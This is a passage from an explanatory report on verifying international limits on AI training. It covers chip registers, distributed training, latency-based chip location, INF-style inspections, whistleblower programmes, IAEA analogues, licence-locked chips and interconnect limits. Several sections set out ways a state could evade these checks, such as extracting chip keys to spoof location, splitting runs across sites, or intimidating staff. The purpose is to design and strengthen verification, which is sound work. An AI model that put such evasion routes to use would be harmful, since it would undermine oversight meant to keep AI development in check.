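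The last source is consumer graphics cards. At the rate Baker and colleagues give, it would take about 120,000 high-end gaming cards to match 40,000 H100s. The cards have less memory and slower connections, so the real number would be higher. Scher and Thiergart think whistleblowers or intelligence agencies would probably notice anyone collecting that many cards, although cryptocurrency miners have shown that people can pool them. According to MIRI's *Summary* of their work, most graphics cards outside data centres were still not powerful enough to need monitoring as of March 2026. That seems right for a run on the scale of Grok 4. But the 10^25 FLOP run would take only about 2,400 cards, which would fit in a warehouse, and registering every gaming computer to prevent it would be far too intrusive.

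So MIRI's case is strongest for chips that have yet to be made. More than enough existing chips for a large project could already be missing from a register when it starts, so the Verifier would still need to search for hidden data centres.

### Training spread over many sites

The chips in a training run usually pool their results after every step. This is quick within one building, but between buildings it can take longer than the calculation itself. For example, if a model has 400 billion weights stored in two bytes each, sending one full set of updates between sites at 100 gigabits per second takes about 64 seconds. If the calculation for each step takes 20 seconds, pooling after every step would make the run take about four times as long.

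Distributed training reduces this delay by letting each site take many steps alone before the sites combine their results. If they combine results every 100 steps, the 64 seconds add about 3 per cent to 2,000 seconds of calculation. The sites' copies of the model diverge in the meantime, so the run may need more computation to produce an equally good model.

There is good evidence that a company can train a model across several of its own data centres. Google trained its first Gemini models this way, using a private network fast enough to pool results at every step. Demonstrations over ordinary Internet connections have been much smaller. In late 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained a model with 10 billion weights on a trillion tokens, using computers on three continents. By the usual rule of 6 FLOP per weight per token, that is 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 8,000 times less than the estimate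 for Grok 4. The gap has probably narrowed since then, but a secret run on the scale of Grok 4 would be well beyond what that experiment showed. A state might instead lay private fibre between its sites, which investigators could also look for.

Scher and Thiergart expect states to accept the loss of efficiency. In their hypothetical example, a run split among 20 data centres costs 30 per cent more than a centralised one, which they consider well within the budget of a government determined to cheat. A 30 per cent penalty would raise the hidden project's requirement from 40,000 chips to 52,000. At $50,000 each, the extra chips would cost $600 million.

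Splitting the project makes the buildings harder to find, but in this case it increases the number of chips. Distributed training is therefore a strong reason to prefer a register of chips. It also means inspectors have to visit much smaller data centres to see what the registered chips are doing, since each centre might be contributing to a larger run.

### Better algorithms

More efficient algorithms also reduce the number of chips a hidden project needs. Scher and Thiergart cite estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance falls by a factor of about three each year, and that the calculation chips do per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. If both trends continued, the hidden project would shrink as follows.

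| Years later | Computation for the same capability (FLOP) | Chips of the original kind | Power with those chips | Power with the latest chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 × 10^26 | 40,000 | 60 MW | 60 MW |
| 1 | 1.7 × 10^26 | 13,000 | 20 MW | 12.5 MW |
| 2 | 5.6 × 10^25 | 4,400 | 6.7 MW | 2.6 MW |
| 3 | 1.9 × 10^25 | 1,500 | 2.2 MW | 0.5 MW |

After three years, a project that once needed a large data centre could run on 1,500 chips, but the number of unregistered chips in the world would not have fallen in proportion.

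The factor of three is uncertain and may be too high for small projects. In 2025 Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested many of the individual improvements behind the estimate. They found that much of the measured gain came from the switch to the transformer, the design that most language models use, and that this gain grows with the amount of computation. By their account, small models have improved much more slowly than people had assumed, so a state that wanted to repeat Grok 4 with 1,500 chips might wait longer than the table indicates. But AI systems are taking over some AI research, which Scher and Thiergart warn could speed up the search for better algorithms.

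Better algorithms also help the companies that train openly on far more chips, so a hidden project would probably stay behind the best declared models. The Verifier could therefore raise its threshold over time if it only has to make sure nobody secretly builds the world's most capable model. If it has to stop anyone from reaching a fixed level of capability, it must lower the threshold every year, so Baker and colleagues do not expect to hold any capability back forever. To gain time, they offer the costly option of limiting how many chips the world makes.

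### Locating a chip from signal delay

Inspectors can't visit millions of chips very often. A chip with a suitable private key could instead report its approximate location through the attestation exchange described earlier. A server at a known place sends the random number and measures how long the signed reply takes. No signal travels faster than light, so

greatest possible distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

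Light in an optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server in Singapore queries a chip and gets an answer in 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,000 kilometres, because the signal has to travel both ways. Radio signals travel about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a cautious Verifier would allow 1,500. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, so the chip can't be there.

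Real signals take indirect routes and wait in network equipment, which makes a chip seem farther away than it is. The owner can add delay but cannot remove any. The method can therefore show that a chip is near a server, but not that it is far away. With servers in several places, the Verifier can draw a circle around each and conclude that the chip is where the circles overlap. This locates the chip only to a region, which may suit a government that doesn't want to reveal the exact position of a military cluster.

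A fast response proves that something holding the chip's private key was inside the circle at that moment. If the owner has extracted the key, a small computer in Singapore can respond in place of a chip in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main weakness. One possible remedy, related to the subject of *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* (2026), is to recognise a chip by small physical differences instead of a stored key. Another is to put the key in a separate security processor and seal it in an enclosure with the AI chip. Scher and Thiergart estimated that this would take one or two years to develop, plus a year to manufacture and fit to existing chips.

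Even an accurate location report does not show what a chip is computing or whether someone in another country is using it over the Internet. As with attestation, a missed reply proves little, so someone still has to check in person. Chips that were never enrolled will not report to any server.

### Products and legislation in late 2026

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) reports that engineers have built a basic prototype of the delay method for the H100, and suggests that chipmakers could add the feature to existing chips with a firmware update. By the end of 2025, NVIDIA had privately demonstrated optional software that times messages between a customer's chips and NVIDIA's servers. An NVIDIA official quoted in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* (2025) said the software was about as accurate as other Internet-based services.

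Converge Digest's *NVIDIA's New GPU Fleet Intelligence Platform* (2026) reports that in May 2026 NVIDIA made Fleet Intelligence, a free service for monitoring large numbers of chips, generally available. On 30 November NVIDIA announced that some cloud companies outside the United States would have to use the service to confirm the identity and location of their chips for US government audits. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* (2026) adds that NVIDIA will check customers' sites after delivery and that the service covers more than 100,000 chips. That figure is at most 7 per cent of the H100s NVIDIA was expected to ship in 2024 alone. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* (2026) reports that NVIDIA has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or what penalties it will impose.

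Congress has been considering a legal requirement for chip tracking since May 2025, when members introduced the Chip Security Act. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking rules "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said in November that NVIDIA's staff had privately told him tracking was feasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) notes that the staff put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not confirm his account. NVIDIA's announcement two weeks later makes it hard to argue that tracking is infeasible for cooperative customers.

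The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act unanimously in March. Eastland reported that by 4 December congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad. It would not necessarily require every chip to respond to a server, because the March text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), counts "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as a sufficient mechanism. The text also gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that the audits do not have to be random. The objection is sound because an owner who knows the date of an audit can prepare for it.

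An American export law is also much narrower than a treaty. It would help the United States find American chips that have gone to China, but China would learn nothing from it about chips that stay in the United States. Nor would it cover the chips that Huawei makes for Chinese customers. For a treaty, each side would need servers it trusts near the other's data centres, and chips whose keys neither the owner nor the manufacturer could copy. NVIDIA's service, however, relies on NVIDIA to make the chips and run the servers.

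## Inspectors, interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies

A state that hides chips from a register still needs people to move them, install them and write the code they run, and any of these people could tell the rival state. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors that developers listed for three well-known models: 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. The lists probably leave out others who might notice a violation, such as builders, maintenance staff and suppliers. Tampering with chips would involve even more people. An interviewee with experience in hardware manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing chip's design.

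People matter even more if a treaty restricts research as well as computing, as the draft by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) does. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, cites an estimate that developing about half of the new algorithms in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100s. No register could reliably catch work on such a small scale. Scher describes 28 ways to check rules on research, and puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects.

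These methods also need little new technology. Scher and Thiergart rate whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible in under a year. This rating is about how quickly states could set them up, and doesn't cover whether they would catch a determined cheat.

### Inspecting a data centre

Nobody has negotiated rules for inspecting AI data centres, but the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on detailed rules for missile bases. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 gave them three years to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. Each side had relied on its own satellites and spies to check earlier nuclear agreements. Now each could also send inspectors. FAS, the Federation of American Scientists, publishes the inspection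 protocol, under which a visit to a base went roughly like this:

1. The inspecting side announced when its team of up to ten would land at an agreed airport. The host examined the team's equipment there to make sure it had no unrelated use.
2. After landing, the team leader named the site. The host had to get the team there within nine hours.
3. Inspectors could watch the exits, and no vehicle big enough to carry a banned missile could leave until they had checked it.
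4. After a briefing of up to an hour, they had 24 hours to look round. The host could agree to eight more.
5. Both sides signed a report before the team left, including any questions they had not settled.

The protocol also protected the host's secrets. Inspectors could ask for a photograph, but the host's escort took it with the inspectors' instant camera, and each side kept a print. Inspectors could look at a missile and measure it but not open it. They could only measure the outside of a container that was too small for a banned missile, but if it was large enough to hold one and the host said it didn't, they could usually weigh it or look inside. At some sites the host could keep an object covered and prove that it was not a missile by lifting part of the cover, or by weighing or measuring the object.

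Much of this would apply to a data centre. The host could switch off screens, cover unrelated equipment and take the photographs. Harack and colleagues are optimistic because an inspector walking through would see only what they came to check: the layout of the building, the hardware and the connections between machines. Looking at the chips does not show what they are computing, so inspectors would check the hardware and the monitoring devices, and the devices would be used to check the computation. Inspectors could compare chips with the register, examine the seals on enclosures and trace cables to look for connections that bypass the network taps.

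The size rule would not work for AI chips. It kept inspectors out of most containers on a base because missiles are too large to fit in them, but an AI chip fits in a briefcase. Inspectors at the exits would have to search bags, and inspectors inside would have a reason to open almost every cupboard.

Inspectors would also have little time. The 10,000 chips in the earlier example fill 1,250 servers. Ten inspectors working in pairs for 24 hours without a break would have less than six minutes for each server. If they checked a random sample of 300 servers, they would have 24 minutes for each and, as with the chips taken apart earlier, would probably detect tampering that affected 1 per cent of the servers. Harack and colleagues consider frequent full inspections infeasible with millions of chips in the world. They propose inspecting everything once, then returning for random checks, after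 repairs, or when the Verifier asks to see a particular place.

A challenge inspection is the obvious way to follow up a report of a hidden site. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member state demand one at any facility in another member state, at short notice, and the host cannot refuse. Scher notes that no state has ever used this right. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could demand access for reasons unrelated to the treaty. They advise governments to keep AI chips away from weapons and other equipment that inspectors must not see. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve each search.

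Some inspectors could stay permanently. The Soviet factory at Votkinsk had made the SS-20, which the treaty banned, and still made the larger SS-25, which it allowed. Up to 30 American inspectors monitored the gate to make sure no SS-20 left in an SS-25's canister. They could weigh and measure departing vehicles, and look inside canisters eight times a year. Scher proposes full-time auditors at leading AI companies, like the inspectors the US nuclear regulator has kept at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Long postings can build trust. The Moscow Times (2012) reports that the inspections led to lasting friendships between former adversaries, and even to marriages. Long postings also give both sides' intelligence services more chances to recruit someone.

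The two sides kept working on the inspection rules after they agreed on the protocol. According to the U.S. Department of State, the treaty's commission met 26 times in 13 years, and the two sides amended their memorandum on inspection procedures 16 times. *Implementing the INF-Treaty* explains that many of the missiles were in other countries, which had to consent to inspections there. An AI treaty would face the same problem with data centres that American or Chinese companies run abroad, and the hardware it covered would change much faster than missiles did.

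### A way for employees to report violations

Baker and colleagues design their whistleblower programme for employees whose own government may be watching them. Encrypted messages offer little protection if the state can film the employee typing or has tampered with the computer. The Prover would therefore have to send relevant employees regularly to a nearby office that the Verifier secures. All visits would last the same time, so that a long visit would not identify a whistleblower.

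At the office, employees would read the Prover's declarations about their own work on a computer that the Prover had loaded. A representative of each side would supervise but could not see the screen. The Verifier would take only a hash from the computer, to confirm that the declarations matched those it had received elsewhere. Reading the declarations can let an employee expose a violation they did not know about. For example, an engineer who remembers a job using 10,000 chips would notice if the declaration listed 6,000.

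The two sides would agree beforehand on what employees may reveal and what the Verifier may ask. Employees could describe a violation and say where to look for evidence, but they could not hand over models, data or code. If the Verifier pressed them for trade secrets, they could tell their employer. Harack and colleagues describe a stricter version in which each visitor passes on a single bit, and both sides see only the combined result.

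The Prover might send impostors or keep the best-informed people away. The Verifier could compare the visitors with the names on published papers, test whether they know what someone in their job should know, and check whether the team is unusually small. Anyone in the group could also report the deception. TSMC and Amazon's cloud business have around 100,000 employees each, too many for regular visits, so the programme would have to concentrate on the most relevant staff.

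Employees also need a reason to take the risk of reporting violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, gives whistleblowers 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties it collects. According to Scher, it has paid them over $2 billion since 2010. A treaty violation may produce no fine to share, so governments would probably have to set aside money for rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to whistleblowers and their families, and Harack and colleagues suggest permanent sanctuary in a non-aligned country.

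Leaders could also order their staff to report violations. Scher gives the example of CIA Director James Schlesinger, who in 1973 ordered all employees to report activities outside the agency's charter. But a leader who intends to cheat can publicly give such an order, then privately tell staff to ignore it.

Rewards may tempt people to invent violations. Baker and colleagues propose paying only when someone can confirm the allegation independently. That would discourage false claims made for money, but not those made out of spite or on the orders of an intelligence service.

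### The arithmetic of leaks

Suppose n people know enough to expose a violation, and each independently reports it with probability q over the life of the project. The chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − q)^n

| People who know | q = 0.1% | q = 1% | q = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20, a small secret team | 2% | 18% | 64% |
| 85, GPT-4's core contributors | 8% | 57% | 99% |
| 287, all GPT-4 contributors | 25% | 94% | over 99.9% |
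| 1,254, all Gemini contributors | 71% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If everyone who works on a large model knows what it is for, even a 1 per cent chance of each person leaking makes a leak very likely. A cheating state could therefore try to lower n by telling only a few people the project's purpose, and q by choosing loyal people and watching them closely. Showing employees the declarations helps to raise n, because people who know only part of the work may still notice a mistake. But this does not help if the state never sends those employees to the office.

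Nobody knows q, the chance that any one employee would report, for a secret government AI project, and employees would not really decide independently. If there is a 50 per cent chance that the state intimidates the whole workforce into silence, and otherwise each person has a 2 per cent chance of reporting, the average q is still 1 per cent. But the chance that at least one of 287 people reports falls from 94 to about 50 per cent, and hiring more people would barely raise it. Harack and colleagues warn that a state could threaten employees' families in private, or threaten to punish the whole group if anyone talked, and that the Verifier would have no way to show that the state had not done so.

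The formula also applies to false reports. If each of 1,254 people at an honest company has a 0.1 per cent chance of making a false accusation, there is a 71 per cent chance of at least one. A report can therefore justify an inspection without proving a violation.

### Interviews and lie detection

People may reveal a violation by accident as well as by whistleblowing. Baker and colleagues propose that the Verifier interview employees separately on agreed topics and look for inconsistencies. If two engineers who supposedly worked on the same 90-day run disagree about when it stopped, the Verifier can ask for the logs. The Chemical Weapons Convention already allows inspectors to interview staff at the facilities they visit. Scher and Thiergart recommend holding interviews in neutral locations and guaranteeing the interviewees' safety.

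But a loyal team can rehearse its answers. Harack and colleagues add that a Prover could usually keep the people who know about a violation away from the interviewers. They also call interviews a blunt instrument, because a military engineer answering questions about compliance might reveal something unrelated. In their view, a state with important secrets would never agree to an interview system strong enough to be reliable.

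Better lie detection would help, but current methods are poor. The CIA and NSA require all their personnel to take polygraph tests, which record bodily signs of stress, although scientists have not established that these tests are reliable for screening. Suppose a test catches 80 per cent of liars and wrongly flags 10 per cent of honest people. If 10 of 1,000 employees are hiding a violation, the test flags about 107 people, of whom 8 are liars. If nobody is hiding anything, it still flags about 100, so the Verifier could hardly tell the two cases apart.

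Scher favours research into better lie detection and thinks even a weak signal could prompt further investigation. Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing the technology, because governments could abuse it. Their caution seems right, since a state could also use a reliable lie detector to find its own potential whistleblowers.

### What intelligence agencies can find and what they can show

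Intelligence agencies can work without the Prover's cooperation. They can get information from people (human intelligence), intercept communications (signals intelligence) and break into computers (cyber intelligence). Together with satellites, these methods could uncover sites and projects that the Prover never declared. Scher adds that financial records might reveal someone renting chips or hiring researchers, and that agents could pose as recruiters for a secret project to see who would join. According to Baker and colleagues, the IAEA has often learned of violations from national agencies.

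Baker and colleagues suggest that a country with weak intelligence services could rely on the United States and China, as rivals, to watch each other. This works only as long as neither power has a reason to overlook the other's violations.

Harack and colleagues do not expect intelligence to reliably reveal what a rival's chips compute. Security practices change, and one side may see much more than the other. A data centre secure enough to stop thieves from copying its models will also be hard for foreign agencies to enter.

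Even good intelligence may be hard to use. Showing evidence to an international body can reveal how an intelligence agency got it, a problem that the political scientists Allison Carnegie and Austin Carson call the disclosure dilemma. If only four people have seen a document, publishing it could expose the one who passed it on. If the agency publishes only its conclusion, the accused state can deny everything and other governments have to decide whom to believe.

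This problem arose under the INF Treaty after its inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned missile but kept much of its evidence secret, and Russia denied the charge. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal, according to the Atomic Archive's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty*. An intelligence agency can sometimes avoid this problem by telling inspectors where to look, so they can find evidence they are free to show. This works only if the inspectors have a right to inspect the site and the host country cannot clear it out before they arrive.

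### How much weight these methods can bear

Baker and colleagues sort their methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle expose any kind of violation by itself. Whistleblower programmes, interviews and national intelligence are three of the six. But they say it is unclear how effective any of the three would be. Harack and colleagues would use methods that rely on personnel only alongside hardware monitoring. They think whistleblower programmes can help in fairly open fields, such as academic research in open societies, but not in armed forces or secret government projects. The two groups disagree less than this suggests, because Baker and colleagues also doubt that rewarding and protecting whistleblowers would overcome a major effort to keep a team small and loyal.

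Counting these as three separate layers also overstates the protection they provide. If a Prover has a 30 per cent chance of evading each of three independent checks, it has a 2.7 per cent chance of evading them all. But people too loyal or frightened to report a violation are also likely to lie in an interview and refuse to spy for another country. If the same loyalty or fear defeats all three checks, the chance of evasion stays near 30 per cent. Intercepting messages and hacking computers are more independent of the other checks, because they do not require anyone to betray the project. For a secret military programme, the three layers therefore seem closer to two independent ones.

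These methods are most useful at the start of an agreement, while engineers are still building and testing the hardware. They could also make the hardware harder to defeat, because tampering with it requires specialists. A security researcher told Baker and colleagues that the United States had only 100 to 200 hardware security researchers. A Verifier could therefore try to identify the leading ones and give them a chance to report tampering.

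Later, AI systems may do most of the research, leaving fewer people who could report a violation, though managers, builders and maintenance staff would probably remain. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could also require these systems to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them. A cheating state could remove that training, but the people it told to do so would then know about the violation.

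## Institutions, and enforcement after a violation

A whistleblower's report or an odd meter reading has to reach somebody who can decide what it means and act on it. In the nuclear field, IAEA inspectors report an apparent violation to the agency's Director General, who passes it to the Board of Governors, a group of 35 member states. If the Board finds that a state has broken its safeguards agreement, it tells the state to correct the violation and reports the violation to the UN Security Council. The agency can cut off its own assistance, ask for the return of equipment and suspend the state's membership rights, but any harsher penalty is up to governments.

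Enforcement after a violation can be slow. An opposition group revealed secret Iranian nuclear sites in August 2002. The International Atomic Energy Agency's Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005, and the UN Security Council imposed its first sanctions in December 2006. Enforcement can also fail completely. In 2011 the Board reported Syria to the Security Council for building an undeclared reactor, and the Council did nothing. Russia and China, which both have vetoes on the Council, had voted against the report.

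Both problems would be worse with AI. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year, as in the estimate Scher and Thiergart cite, it would fall more than a hundredfold in the time it took to impose sanctions on Iran. The United States and China could also each veto any Security Council sanctions against themselves. An AI agency could copy the IAEA's methods for finding facts, but it would need to report its findings to a body other than the Council.

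### Which nuclear tools carry over

Krawec (2026), in *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, looked for AI equivalents of 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme. She asked how hard each equivalent would be to build, whether it would need cooperation between states, who would be willing to use it and how long it would take. She discussed three in detail.

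| IAEA tool | AI equivalent | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|
| A database of news, research papers, social media posts and other open sources | A public database of model releases, chip shipments, patents and research | High |
| Voluntary reports, for example on trade that a state need not declare | Companies publish more about incidents, outside audits and safety tests | Medium |
| A complete list of the nuclear material at a site | A confidential list of the hardware in a data centre | Low |

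The IAEA's database collects new items twice a day, and analysts spend between five minutes and an hour a day checking the entries for their assigned countries. Krawec rates a similar database for AI highly because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. But the ratings measure how easy each tool would be to set up, and the easiest one would provide the weakest evidence, because a government can keep a secret project out of the news and out of a voluntary report.

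The hardware list gets a low rating because no institution has the power to demand one. Scher and Thiergart rated a register of chips as highly feasible in under a year, but they assumed that states would let inspectors in. The two ratings are compatible and together suggest that the obstacle is political.

The list is also the tool that carries over best once states do agree. The IAEA uses it to draw up a material balance:

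missing = opening stock + arrivals − departures − stock counted at the end

Suppose a data centre starts the year with 10,000 chips, receives 2,000 and scraps 300 under supervision. Inspectors should then count 11,700. If they count 11,650, the owner has to explain what happened to the other 50. This accounting works for chips, as it does for plutonium, because removing some reduces what is left, but it does not work for models because copying a model leaves the original in place.

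The IAEA's timetable would also have to change. The agency draws its conclusions about each state roughly once a year, and a state could complete four 90-day training runs in that time.

Krawec also wants to borrow the IAEA's practice of checking a state's declarations against what inspectors collect and information from other sources. Researchers could start on this without a new treaty body. She suggests an initiative on verification, perhaps within the OECD's Global Partnership on AI. IFP, an American think tank, similarly recommends that countries with national AI institutes work together on the technical capacity for verification.

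### Certifying states and shutting out the rest

States could enforce AI rules through trade instead of the Security Council. In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Trager and colleagues propose an international organisation that would certify states. It would work as follows:

1. The organisation sets minimum standards for how a state regulates civilian AI.
2. It checks whether the state's laws and regulators meet them. Supervising individual companies remains the state's job.
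3. Certified states ban imports of goods that embody AI from uncertified states.
4. They also refuse to sell uncertified states AI chips and other specialised inputs.
5. The organisation can make both bans a condition of certification, so a state that keeps trading with outsiders risks becoming one.

Certifying states keeps foreign auditors out of companies, so it exposes fewer secrets than inspecting data centres. The organisation would also have to assess at most a couple of hundred states. But a state could pass excellent laws and exempt its own secret laboratory, and an audit of its regulators might never reveal this.

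Aviation provides the clearest precedent. The International Civil Aviation Organization sets standards and audits how well states supervise their airlines, and the United States limits flights by airlines from countries that fall short. It downgraded Mexico in May 2021, and Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States until September 2023. In shipping, the International Maritime Organization sets the rules, and ports can detain a foreign ship that breaks them, even if the ship's own government objects. In finance, the Financial Action Task Force lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks become wary of those countries, which gives their governments a strong reason to get off the list.

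These enforcement measures all work best against a state that needs other states more than they need it. The Financial Action Task Force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but did not blacklist it, although Ukraine asked it to. Iran and Russia have continued to export oil on old tankers with obscure owners and doubtful insurance, partly because buyers in China and India want the oil.

China would be harder to exclude than either of them. Many states trade more with China than with the United States, and it is hard to say which Chinese goods embody AI. A car might have an AI driving system, or its designers might only have used a chatbot. A narrow definition of these goods would leave most trade untouched, while a broad one would ask members to stop buying a large share of everything China makes. Some members would probably give up certification instead, and China could set up a rival organisation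 for them. It would also be hard for the members to exclude the United States, because American companies design most of the chips they would be threatening to withhold.

The import ban therefore looks most useful for making smaller states comply after the two largest have agreed. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) starts with such an agreement, in the form of a coalition led by the United States and China. The proposal by Trager and colleagues is also limited to civilian AI, so it would not cover any state's military programme.

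Withholding chips is the more practical of the two bans, because a customs officer can recognise a chip more easily than tell whether AI contributed to a car. Somebody still has to check that exported chips stay with the declared buyer. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* considers three candidates for this job: the US Commerce Department's export bureau, the exporting companies and accredited outside auditors. Exporters have a commercial reason to overlook problems, and other states would hardly trust an American bureau to judge whether American companies were complying.

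### Rivals checking each other, or an international body

Harack and colleagues distinguish direct verification, in which rivals check each other, as the two parties to the INF Treaty did, from indirect verification, in which an institution checks for them, as the IAEA does for its members.

Baker and colleagues think a Prover may trust a third party more easily than a rival, because the rival has more reason to steal secrets or sabotage equipment. But a third party takes longer to set up and lacks intelligence services comparable to a major state's. It can ask states to share intelligence, though each will choose what to share according to its own interests.

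A member state can also use an international body as cover for spying. In 1999 American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the UN inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. An AI agency would need experts on leading models and chips, many of whom have worked for American or Chinese companies.

The strongest argument for an institution is that, after the checking, third countries would give more weight to a finding by staff from many states than to one rival's accusation against another. They know that the accuser may want a pretext to leave the agreement. Their support matters if the penalty is a trade restriction.

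States can combine the two approaches. Argentina and Brazil, once nuclear rivals, set up a joint agency in 1991 that sends each country's inspectors to the other's nuclear sites. The IAEA inspects the same sites and reaches its own conclusions. Baker and colleagues suggest a smaller compromise, in which a national verification office hires citizens of third countries to conduct interviews. The most realistic arrangement for the United States and China seems to be checking each other directly, with an international body as a witness. Each could use its own intelligence and experts, and that body could tell other governments whether an accusation had any basis.

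### Where the shared facilities would stand

The parties also have to decide where to put the neutral data centre that tests secret models, and any system that issues licences to chips. Harack and colleagues treat both decisions as political. According to CADE's *Toward trust and oversight in advanced AI*, the UN's Scientific Advisory Board has also suggested jointly operated data centres, in a brief that is not an official UN position. The location matters most if the agreement breaks down, because whoever controls the territory can send in soldiers.

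| Location | What the host could do to the test centre | What the host could do to the licensing system |
|---|---|---|
| Prover's territory | Seize the Verifier's machines and secret tests | Seize the signing keys and license its own chips |
| Verifier's territory | Seize encrypted copies of the Prover's models | Refuse licences and stop the Prover's chips |
| A third country | Hand one side's secrets to the other | Close the system or give one side control |

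A state can end monitoring quickly. In December 2002 North Korea removed IAEA seals and cameras from its reactor site and expelled the inspectors, and the next month it announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. That treaty requires three months' notice, and the INF Treaty required six. A notice period gives both sides time to recover their property, but only if the departing state honours it.

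The two sides could limit the damage from a seizure by building one test centre in each country and testing each state's models at home. A state that seized the centre on its own soil would recover its own models and gain the other side's test questions and some computers, but it would learn nothing about the other side's models. But the Prover's security services would surround the building, so the Verifier would have to guard more carefully against tampering.

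Encryption with keys from both parties protects the data in the centre, but it can't make a state keep cooperating. After a withdrawal, the Verifier would still hold years of cryptographic commitments to the Prover's records, but could learn almost nothing from those commitments without the records themselves. Storing full copies of the records in the centre might let the parties settle old accusations later, but it would also make the centre a much more tempting target than if it deleted everything after each test.

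### Chips that refuse unlicensed work

A compliance-locked chip will not run forbidden work, or runs it too slowly to be useful. Baker and colleagues describe a version in which each chip slows down unless it regularly receives a signed licence. The Verifier issues the licence after examining certificates of the chip's earlier jobs. In a more ambitious version, the chip would check its own work and need no outside approval. Harack and colleagues also list licences for a particular model, with separate ones for training and running it.

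Licensing would help with hidden data centres. If a state moved locked chips to a secret site and stopped reporting, the chips would work only until their licences expired. This works only for chips that have the lock, and Baker and colleagues point out that someone still has to find older chips and watch the factories. They also say that making the lock tamper-proof is a major technical challenge.

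The length of the licence determines how much computing a state could do after withdrawing. At 40 per cent utilisation, the 10,000 chips in the earlier example perform about 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP in 30 days, so a 30-day licence would let the state finish one model at the threshold. A million chips could do the same in seven hours. Licences for a large state would therefore have to be very short, or cover a set amount of computation instead of a period of time. But if licences last only a few hours, a broken licensing server could stop hospitals, banks and armed forces from using AI the same day.

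A hostile Verifier could do this on purpose, perhaps at the start of a war. So could a hacker who got into the system. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Suppose n parties can sign licences and a chip needs k signatures. Then any k parties can together license forbidden work, and any

n − k + 1 parties

can shut down an honest state by refusing to sign. With five signers and a rule of two signatures, four have to refuse before the chips stop, but a Prover that is one of the five needs only one ally to license anything it likes. With a rule of four, the Prover needs three allies, but any two parties can switch it off. The two numbers always add up to n + 1, so for a given number of signers, making one kind of abuse harder makes the other easier. More signers would help against both, provided that they did not simply follow the United States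 or China.

Baker and colleagues also offer a milder design, in which a few of the Prover's own chips issue the licences and the Verifier monitors every message to and from them. The Verifier can see each licence but cannot block it, so it cannot shut down the Prover's chips by withholding licences. Someone might sabotage the chips that issue licences, so the Prover would keep spares in highly secure places. This design gives up automatic enforcement, but rival states would probably accept it more readily than one that gives the Verifier a veto.

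### Limits on connections between chips

Another approach is to sell chips in "fixed sets", groups of chips that exchange data quickly with each other but slowly with anything outside the group. Training a large model requires chips to combine their results constantly, whereas a group used to answer users' questions mostly sends out text.

Cankaya estimates that a group of 256 chips needs about 0.77 gigabits per second to serve its users, so a limit of 1 gigabit per second would barely affect that service. But sending one full set of updates for a model with 400 billion weights at that speed takes 6,400 seconds, or nearly two hours. If the calculation for each training step takes 20 seconds and the groups pool their results after every step, training takes about 320 times as long.

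Distributed training weakens the limit. If the groups pool their results only every 1,000 steps, the delay adds 32 per cent, close to the penalty that Scher and Thiergart expect a cheating government to accept. The groups' copies of the model would drift far apart between poolings, and it is unclear how well such training would work for a leading model.

Smaller groups of connected chips would be safer because training a model takes more memory than running it. Running the 400-billion-weight model takes about 400 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which fits on eight chips with 80 gigabytes each. Training it by the usual methods takes about 16 bytes per weight, or 6,400 gigabytes, which is too much for those eight chips. But NVIDIA's newer racks connect 72 chips with more than twice as much memory each, and one rack could hold the whole training job. The industry is moving towards larger groups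 because they also run large models faster, so a strict limit on group size would slow ordinary services.

Connection limits are harder to abuse than licences because they don't need renewal and nobody can use them to switch off a rival's data centre in a crisis. The main danger is that the chipmaker or its government keeps a secret way to lift the limit on its own chips.

Baker and colleagues note that fixed sets would also simplify verification. If a rule covers only training, and most chips cannot practically train a large model, the Verifier can ignore what those chips are doing and concentrate on the rest.

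### The hardwired pause

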